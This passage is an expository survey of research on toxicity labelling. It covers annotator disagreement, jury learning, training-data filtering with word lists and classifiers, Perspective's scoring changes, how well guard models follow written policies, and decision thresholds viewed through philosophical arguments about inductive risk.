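The annotators' answers also help explain Perspective's record with reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For the N-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to Black annotators' answers when they imagined an author who wasn't Black (an average gap of 0.14) than when they imagined a Black author (0.42).

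Three members of a group, the number in *ModelCitizens*, cannot represent the whole group on a question as personal as reclaimed slurs, but that does not make out-group annotators a better choice.

### Facts, rules and opinions

Annotators from the same pool can give different labels when the question changes. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four simple invented rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a large dog or a meal with a lot of sugar.

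The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each rule. Twenty crowdworkers answered factual questions about each item, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the rule. If a worker said any of the three features was present, the researchers counted this as a judgment that the item broke the rule. Another twenty workers read the rule and said whether each item broke it.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules, although both methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling workers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or a school, did not remove the gap.

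Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone. The number of questions may also contribute. A worker who wrongly sees each of the three features one time in ten would report at least one of them in about 27% of harmless items (1 − 0.9³), while a worker who answers a single question has only one chance to make that mistake. This is probably not the whole explanation, because workers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they had not seen the rule.

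Classifiers trained on the factual answers also flagged more items that people who had read the rule considered acceptable. Training on those answers reduced accuracy about as much as adding errors to 20–40% of the training labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective as a system that uses factual labels of toxicity to enforce rules. Someone who finds a comment a little rude may not think a site should remove it. In the experiment, however, changing the question made a significant difference to only 3.5% of comments, or about 10% when workers knew about the setting, so it may explain only a small part of Perspective's false positives.

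In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish instructions that invite annotators to give their own opinions from instructions that tell them to apply a standard somebody else has written. They had 60 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Twenty answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", twenty received detailed guidelines, and twenty only a short definition of hate speech.

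Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa on the same scale as alpha, was 0.20 when annotators gave their personal opinions, 0.78 when they had the guidelines and 0.15 when they had only the short definition. The last group apparently fell back on their own opinions. The same problem may affect toxicity datasets, because Jigsaw's published definitions were also only a sentence long. Röttger and colleagues argue that a dataset made this way is of little use, since its labels neither follow one standard consistently nor show clearly what people's opinions are.

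They don't consider either kind of instruction better in general. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful has to ask annotators for their opinions and needs enough of them to represent the population. A company with a content policy needs annotators to apply it. Written guidelines also let outsiders read the standard and challenge it.

Guidelines that called every use of the N-word hateful would produce high agreement, but annotators who followed them would label a lot of friendly African American English (AAE) as hate speech. Sap and colleagues gave annotators better guidance for AAE tweets in their dialect experiment, but that guidance was also the researchers' choice.

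A list of categories can also leave out what annotators want to report. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people whether 1,000 AI-generated images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and invited them to add comments. Many of the 5,372 comments gave other reasons for concern, such as distorted faces that people found frightening. Some annotators mentioned fear even when they had marked an image as not harmful. The comments may overrepresent people with strong reactions, because a third of the annotators never wrote one.

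Annotators in this study consistently thought the images would be more harmful to others than to themselves. If the same is true of comments, this is further evidence that a comment more easily meets Jigsaw's definition of toxicity when the definition refers to "someone" leaving a discussion than when it refers to "you".

### Clients and labelling companies

Most of these studies treat annotators as people with opinions to report, but commercial annotators often have little chance to report them. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label pictures for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also interviewed managers at other labelling companies and staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled pictures.

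In one of the Sofia projects, a client wanted faces labeled to train a facial recognition program for phones. Its emailed instructions allowed two sexes and seven ethnicities: "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". Almost all the company's annotators were refugees from the Middle East, but the list had no Middle Eastern category. The annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked him any questions about it and that the labels were easy to assign. The company's founder said that when annotators were unsure, they asked the client, and "we usually obey everything that they say".

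Annotators on a project in Buenos Aires had more freedom, and they found it uncomfortable. A potential client had asked them to count and classify the vehicles in videos of a petrol station without supplying categories. The team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. They tried to work out what the client would want rather than which categories suited the videos best.

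Miceli and colleagues conclude that research on annotators' personal biases overlooks the people who pay for the labels. In the Sofia project, a more diverse group of annotators could not have changed the list of ethnicities. The workers also had practical reasons not to question it, since the company paid them per picture, sometimes with very short deadlines, and they depended on clients for more work. The evidence comes mainly from two companies. Some of the Sofia annotators also spoke too little English to explain their views in detail, so they may have had doubts they did not express.

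The researchers want clients and labelling companies to record who chose the categories, who resolved disagreements and whose product the labels are for. Later users could then find out where a category came from, though the records would not give annotators more power.

### Ten annotators and two opposite labels

Even with good annotators and clear instructions, developers have to merge the answers into one label. Suppose ten annotators, three of them Black people who speak AAE, label two comments. One comment is "I saw his ass yesterday", in its AAE sense. The other is a coded insult to Black people that most outsiders do not recognise. The table shows how many annotators call each comment toxic and what label each merging method would produce.

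| | "I saw his ass yesterday" | Coded insult |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" answers from the seven outsiders | 6 | 1 |
| "Toxic" answers from the three AAE speakers | 0 | 3 |
| Majority of all ten | Toxic | Harmless |
| Majority of the AAE speakers | Harmless | Toxic |
| Stored fraction | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The majority of all ten annotators and the majority of the AAE speakers give opposite labels for both comments. Storing the fraction postpones the choice between these majorities until a site sets a threshold. At 0.5, the site would flag the first comment and miss the coded insult, just as under majority rule. At 0.3 it would flag both, and at 0.8 neither. No threshold would flag only the insult, because it has the lower score.

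The fraction also doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. A score of 0.6 could come from random disagreement or from a split almost entirely along group lines. To tell which, developers have to keep each answer along with some information about the person who gave it.

### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed a method that uses this information. They train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film website predicts what a viewer will like. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, with equal numbers from four racial groups. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines the ratings into a verdict. It can also show how each juror voted and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

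In the example with ten annotators, if a jury instead had six AAE speakers and six outsiders with the same views, on average 43% of its members would vote "I saw his ass yesterday" toxic and 57% would vote the coded insult toxic. Under majority rule, both labels would then match the AAE speakers' judgment.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the annotators of a large toxicity dataset. The juries changed the classification of 14% of the comments. The method also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

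However, the jurors' votes are predictions, and some have less evidence behind them than others. If the juries had 31.5 times the dataset's share of non-binary people, that share was at most about 3%. The votes of non-binary jurors were therefore predicted by modeling a small part of the dataset's annotators.

### Datasets that keep disagreement

Jury learning needs datasets that record every annotator's answer, and some newer ones also have far more annotators per item than usual. In one part of the DICES dataset, 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's response in each of 350 conversations. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues used these ratings in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) to look for the causes of disagreement. They worked out simple rules that approximated each annotator's decisions and compared them with rules that approximated safety experts'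 decisions.

Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a response unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, a case the instructions did not clearly cover. Judgments also differed between groups. When the chatbot in one conversation recommended tea for a cough, college-educated annotators as a group considered this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less considered it safe. Majority rule treats all these disagreements the same way, although clearer instructions would help only with the first two.

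Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a program flags anything that any group considers unsafe. This would catch the coded insult in the example, but it would not help with "I saw his ass yesterday", which the minority wants the program to leave alone. For AAE and reclaimed slurs, where the usual complaint is too much flagging, the proposal could only increase it.

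For *PLURIHARMS* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. They chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests accounted for 27%. The figures for traits are low partly because the study used requests that ranged from harmless to extremely harmful.

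Individual annotators still had fairly consistent views. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 100 rated requests and had it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error on a 100-point scale was 19.6 points when the examples showed that person's own ratings and 25.4 points when they showed the average ratings of all annotators. This suggests that people differ in ways that a list of their traits mostly does not reveal. A jury with the right numbers of men, women and racial groups may therefore represent the range of opinion rather badly.

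### Who chooses the jury

Someone also has to choose the jury, and small changes can matter. If the AAE speakers in the example had four of the twelve seats instead of six, the average vote for "I saw his ass yesterday" would rise to 57% and the vote for the coded insult would fall to 43%, reversing both labels. Gordon and colleagues claim only that their method is progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A company that wanted to remove fewer comments could try different juries until it found one that did so, and the tool that finds the smallest change needed to reverse a verdict would make this easier.

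Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary classifiers also have a jury, but that nobody chooses it openly. If the ten annotators had included five AAE speakers instead of three, and four of the other five had called "I saw his ass yesterday" toxic, the majority label would have been "harmless". Whoever recruited the annotators would have decided the result, probably without knowing it. The twelve graduate students who reviewed ImageNet's categories were in effect a jury from one university department.

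This is a good answer to anyone who prefers majority rule because it seems neutral, but it does not show that any particular jury is fair. A jury chosen deliberately is easier to criticise than one that arises by accident, but only if the company publishes who is on it, which the method does not require. Gordon and colleagues mention that communities could choose juries democratically, but in their own test the moderators designed the juries alone.

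Another option is to let each reader decide. Chance and colleagues discuss sites where users choose how much toxicity to see or which words to hide. They warn that this shifts the work of moderation onto users. A setting that hides the N-word cannot distinguish a friendly use from a hostile one, so a Black reader would have to see both or hide both. Personal settings may still work for comments that some readers would rather not see, but they don't help an author whose comment a site has removed for everyone, because the site has to make that decision by a single standard.

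## How labels pass into later models

Hiding a comment because of its toxicity score affects that comment's author and readers, but using the same scores to choose a language model's training text can affect everything the model later writes. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, mostly from the web. It has no list of categories that critics could read through, as Crawford and Paglen did with ImageNet's, but older labels may have determined which text went into the collection and how developers evaluated the model. Developers are now also replacing fixed categories with written policies that other language models apply.

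### Filtering text

In 2019 Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages, and used it to train a language model called T5. They left out every page that contained an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which originally kept such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, but filtering pages with the same list removes a whole page of medical advice that uses the word once.

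*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without its word blocklist and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. The researchers grouped a sample of the removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read some of these and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. The list therefore caught a lot of sexual or offensive material, but it also removed many harmless pages.

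They also estimated each page's dialect with the Blodgett program. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The program may again exaggerate the gap by treating swear words as signs of AAE. The list is not the main reason C4 contains so little AAE. By the program's estimate, AAE made up 0.07% of the finished collection and would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

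Later developers have used other filters, including toxicity classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that many said little about filtering. Those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention a method for removing harmful text from the training data. The researchers then tried seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. These are some of the results for Western men and women:

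| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to pages that Reddit users recommended | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The filters for harmful text removed more mentions of women, partly because they removed many mentions of pornographic actresses. The two "quality" filters keep pages that resemble a source the developers consider good. They removed far more text than the others, and more mentions of men, but were poor at removing abuse. The one based on Wikipedia kept 90.5% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

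Quality judgments may exclude more people's writing than toxicity judgments do. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that a language model's ability to predict sentences containing this slang was related to their quality scores but not significantly to their toxicity scores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that quality filtering removes minority dialects because some filters keep text that resembles their training data.

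Some developers still filter training data for toxicity. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers scored web pages in nine languages for toxicity and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each. This rule removes the same share of pages from every language, whether abuse is common or rare in it.

### What detoxifying did to GPT-2

Developers can also try to make a model less toxic after its main training. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to do this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. One method trained it further on non-toxic comments. The others used labelled comments to steer it away from toxic words as it generated text, or to pick the least toxic of ten outputs. The labels came from Civil Comments, the collection that Jigsaw supported.

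The researchers measured how well the model predicted existing tweets, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. If the model gave each of these words a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20, the same as if it had picked at random from 20 words each time.

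One method of steering a language model away from toxic text multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any detoxifying, perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. With another method at its strongest setting, perplexity on the African American English tweets was almost 400 times as high as on the white-aligned versions.

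Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. They judged the detoxified models' continuations less toxic than the original model's but also less on topic, especially when the tweet was in AAE.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels, since toxicity datasets associate African American English and words for minorities with toxicity. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, and further training on any narrow set of comments might also make a model worse at predicting unusual text. They also did not test filtering the original training text, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effects of filters like C4's.

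### Filtering pictures

Developers of image generators need pictures with accurate descriptions, but many descriptions on the web are useless. LAION-400M and several later collections therefore exclude pairs that scored low on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture and a text match.

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues repeated this step on 12.8 million image-text pairs from the CommonPool collection, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. Pairs whose text contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" were less likely to pass than those with words for other groups. Pairs with English text passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other common language.

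The researchers also used Amazon's Rekognition to classify about 11,000 pictures with a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. With another way of estimating gender, the imbalance grew from about 26% to 39%. Faces classified as Asian were the most likely to be removed, followed by white, Latino and Black faces.

These labels are guesses from appearance, with all the problems that brings. Some of the differences may also come from the websites, since some have better descriptions than others. Whatever the reason, the filter changed the balance of the collection, so part of the surplus of men that Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION-400M may come from filtering rather than from the web itself.

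Developers chose CLIP as a filter largely because models trained on the filtered pictures did well on standard tests, including ImageNet classification. Hardly any categories in the usual ImageNet test are of people, so a model can do well on it even if CLIP, which no one instructed to prefer men, has removed many pictures of women from the training data. ImageNet's categories therefore still influence models that were never trained on ImageNet, as well as those built on its old versions.

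### One program as labeller, filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also trained other programs on its scores, treating the scores as human labels.

RealToxicityPrompts, released in 2020, is the best-known test of this kind. It uses about 100,000 sentences from the web, with equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is cut in two. A language model receives the first half, called the prompt, and writes a continuation, which Perspective scores. Perspective's scores therefore determine both which prompts count as toxic and how toxic the continuations are rated.

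If Perspective also filtered the model's training text, the test cannot reveal the filter's mistakes. Suppose two models each write 1,000 replies, including 20 insults and 20 politely worded racist remarks. The first model also writes 30 friendly replies in African American English (AAE) that contain swear words. The second learned from filtered text and writes those 30 in standard English. If Perspective flags the insults and the AAE but misses the polite racism, it will count 50 toxic replies from the first model and 20 from the second. The filter would seem to have cut toxicity by more than half, but a careful reader would count 40 toxic replies from each model, because the filter had removed only the AAE.

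Testing more prompts or more models would not expose this error, because Perspective would make it every time. To find it, people have to judge the replies independently, as Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers did. Even that study was not fully independent, because the researchers used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless.

Jigsaw's updates to its Perspective API also changed the scores of existing text. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while only 232 changed in the other direction. The paper reports a 49% drop in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from about 25,000 to 5,228.

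They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time. Thirteen models got a different result on its main toxicity measure, and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its output was the same, because a more lenient version of Perspective had originally scored the newer models it was ranked against. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so the old rankings still had some value, but small differences between models meant little.

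The rescoring showed that two versions of Perspective gave different scores, but not which version was right. It would not have revealed a mistake that both versions made.

Perspective's influence will outlast its closure. Detoxify, the free classifier, and the classifier used to filter Dolma, a large public collection of training text, were both trained on comments from Jigsaw's competitions. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that the model tends to rate swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

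### Policies written as text

A guard model can take its definition of harm from a written policy that a site supplies with each item. To stop an older classifier from flagging reclaimed slurs, developers had to find new examples, have people label them and retrain the classifier. With a guard model, a site can add a sentence to its policy that allows friendly use of these words within a group. If the site publishes the rule, users can read it and object to it. Two sites can also use the same model with different rules.

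This also suits pictures. The photograph of a breast examination that three companies' services flagged might be acceptable on a medical site but not in an app for small children, so no single label could be right for both.

Several guard models are poor at following the policy they receive. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 pictures and 28 policies on subjects such as nudity, violence and drugs. Nearly every picture was acceptable under some policies and not under others. On the main score, a model gets credit only when it changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes. Six specialised guard models scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100. General-purpose models did better, with 45.5 for GPT-5.4 and 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash.

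The specialised models often flagged a picture because it contained something risky, regardless of the policy. Their training may explain this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that the developers of LlavaGuard, a guard model for pictures, advertised it as configurable but trained and tested it under a single policy. Song and colleagues trained their own model on pairs in which the same picture broke one policy and complied with another, and it scored 72.1. Training can therefore correct the weakness at least partly, though this test favours a model built for it.

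*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) found a similar weakness with text. The researchers took conversations that broke a site's rules, deleted only the broken rules from the policy and asked the models again. A model that follows the policy should now accept the conversation. DynaGuard, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36% of cases, compared with 64% for a small general-purpose model and 82% for a version that reasons before answering. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

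The policy did have some effect on the models. When the researchers deleted all the rules, the models mostly labeled everything safe. Li, Zhao and Xiao were also promoting their own guard model. But if a site deletes a rule and its guard model keeps enforcing it, the judgments in the training labels have in effect replaced the site's, and users who read the published policy will be misled about what they may say.

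### Who writes the policy

A written policy also leaves open whose judgment it expresses. Hartmann and colleagues observe that with guard models, whoever writes the prompt containing the policy chooses the definition. They add that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. If a site changes "insults" to "disrespectful remarks" in its prompt in March without recording the change, a researcher who finds more removals in April may conclude that users have become ruder.

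Many sites will use the policy that comes with the model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models, each using its standard policy, on sentences from the web. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy. Among sentences that older filters had passed, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. For MD-Judge, which came from an academic project, three quarters of the flags on these sentences were for toxicity and the way a text represents people.

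Despite these differences, all three models flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often:

| Guard model | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged. One of those filters was C4's word list, which consists mostly of sexual terms. If more of the flagged sentences about women were advertisements for pornography, the guard models could have been correct to flag more of them.

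Two linguistics students read 500 sentences to decide which ones a language model should learn from, and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. This figure may overstate how often guard models flag text unnecessarily, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Developers also build guard models for a different purpose, to check conversations with chatbots. An advertisement for escorts might be acceptable as training text and still break a chatbot's rules.

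### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems: a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. Two of the researchers co-founded Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They did not test Tuteliq's products, but they argue for its approach, which is to look at what a message does rather than which words it contains.

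The researchers used *HateCheck* and its versions in ten other languages to test whether each system could distinguish hateful posts without slurs or swearing from harmless posts that resemble hate, such as those that quote an insult to condemn it. Like Dixon and colleagues, they measured this with AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they calculated how accurately individual native speakers had labelled the same posts, giving equal weight to hateful and harmless posts.

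| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The word list did no better than guessing in any language. The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the supposedly harmless posts hateful, so the French result is due more to the posts than to the systems.

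Guard models were clearly better than the older classifier in most languages, and the larger ones were better still. But size hardly helped with Arabic or with Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people write it online. The large Qwen3Guard missed 77.1% of the hateful Hindi posts and flagged only 19.9% of the harmless ones, its lowest rate in any language. It would therefore have seemed to treat Hindi speakers best if only false positives were measured. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless posts, more than in any other language, and still missed 15.9% of the hateful ones.

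As in the English results on reclaimed slurs, the guard models used their general safety policies rather than one on hate speech. The posts are also short, artificial examples, and *HateCheck* has been public long enough that the models may have been trained on it.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) compared requests to image generators written in African American English (AAE) and four other varieties of English. One filter tended to flag harmless requests in AAE, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful requests that it caught in standard English. Dialect had little effect on the image generators. A site that combined the two filters could therefore block some harmless requests in AAE and still let through harmful ones.

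### Language models as annotators

Language models now also do some of the labelling. For the picture test by Song and colleagues, three models that can interpret images answered factual questions about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A program took the majority answer to each question as fact and applied each policy's rules to produce the labels. Anyone can therefore trace a label to particular answers and a particular rule, which is rarely possible with a crowdworker's verdict.

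The three models agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 answers. Each picture had about 53 questions, and the answer to most of them was probably an obvious "no", so such high agreement is unsurprising. Models trained on similar material may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds. People who judged the pictures without seeing the labels matched them 88% to 90% of the time.

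At least one question, about "sexual suggestion", was not purely factual. The services that rated women's underwear as racier than men's show how much judgment such a question can involve. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that people report more violations when they answer factual questions than when they read the rule and judge the whole case. Labels built from separate facts may therefore be stricter than a human moderator's judgment, though Song and colleagues do not report whether their labels were too strict.

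For the guard model of Li, Zhao and Xiao, a language model wrote explanations for about 40,000 training examples. It received each example's label and had to justify it. This prevents the explanations from contradicting the labels, but it also made the language model justify any wrong labels. If annotators had labelled a friendly message in African American English unsafe, the guard model would learn the mistake together with an argument for it.

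## Thresholds, the cost of errors and whether a classifier can be value-free

The best threshold for hiding comments depends on how bad a site's operators consider each kind of mistake. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued over whether scientists make a similar value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Their arguments help show which parts of a classifier could be free of value judgments.

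### The threshold formula

Suppose a classifier gives an accurate probability, p, that a comment is toxic. Flagging the comment is a mistake only if it is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p. Leaving it up is a mistake only if it is toxic, which has a probability of p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, also called a false negative. On average, flagging comments like this one costs (1 − p) × C_FP each, and leaving them up costs p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

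(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and if a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Only this ratio matters, so a site can set the threshold without measuring how bad either mistake is on its own.

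A hypothetical site has 400 comments, 100 each with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows the mistakes at each threshold and their total cost, counting each less serious mistake as 1.

| Threshold | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a miss is four times worse | Cost if a false positive is four times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
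| 0.2 | 120 | 10 | 130 | 160 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 210 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 410 | 140 |

Each of the three thresholds does the least total harm under one view of how bad the two mistakes are, even though the comments and their probabilities stay the same. More data could show how many people stop commenting after an insult, or after a site wrongly hides their post, but no data can show how many hidden jokes are as bad as one insult left up. The two mistakes also mostly harm different people, since a false positive harms the author and a miss harms the person insulted.

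Developers often choose a threshold without considering how bad each kind of error is. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 to make false positives and misses nearly equal in number, though it would also suit someone who thought a false positive about three quarters as bad as a miss (0.425/0.575). A developer who maximises accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. If Perspective's scores had been accurate probabilities, which Hartmann and colleagues deny, Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would have suited someone who thought a false positive four times as bad as a miss.

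A site also has to decide what counts as treating groups of users equally. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, discusses this problem using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that a program generally cannot meet three reasonable standards of fairness at once: its scores should be equally reliable for both groups, its false positive rates should be equal, and it should miss the same share of true cases in each group.

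The same conflict can arise with comments. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 comments, and annotators label 100 of the first group's and 200 of the second group's as toxic. For both groups, a classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments, and 80% of the comments it flags are toxic. It wrongly flags 20 of the first group's 900 harmless comments, or 2.2%, and 40 of the second group's 800, or 5%. A flag is equally likely to be correct for either group, but a harmless comment from the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Giving each group its own threshold could equalise the false positive rates, but at least one of the other two rates would then differ between the groups. If biased labels caused the difference between 100 and 200, the matching 80% figures are misleading too.

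### Rudner and Douglas on the risk of error

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that value judgments are part of scientific reasoning itself. He thought the usual arguments for this were too weak. One is that scientists choose which problems to study, but a critic can answer that this choice comes before the research. Another is that scientists have prejudices, but a critic can call these a flaw that good scientists try to remove. Someone defending a toxicity classifier as value-free could likewise answer that the decision to build it came before the engineering, and that biased annotators are a fault to correct.

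Rudner's own argument is harder to answer. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula expresses the same idea in numbers.

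Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas traces the term to Carl Hempel, who was concerned with the final decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

Her main example closely resembles annotation. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not all agree, so they took votes, and an article about the review called agreement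 among four of the seven a "consensus". The new count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will probably miss some cancers, which could lead to weaker rules and put the public at risk. One who calls every doubtful growth cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding each rat's dose could not fully prevent pathologists from considering these consequences, because other liver damage in the slides revealed which rats had received the higher doses. Officials who saw only the totals could not tell how the pathologists had treated the doubtful cases. Someone who downloads a toxicity dataset with only majority labels likewise cannot tell how the annotators treated doubtful comments.

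The comparison is limited because better methods might settle a disagreement between pathologists about whether a growth is cancerous, while annotators may know everything relevant about a comment and still disagree about whether it is toxic.

### Reporting probabilities only

Replying to Rudner, Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence may be strong enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe cannot serve both the vet and the doctor, but if the scientist reports a probability, each can weigh the consequences for their own patient.

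Perspective divided the work similarly. Each site chose its own threshold, so a children's site could set a low one and a forum for comedians could set a high one.

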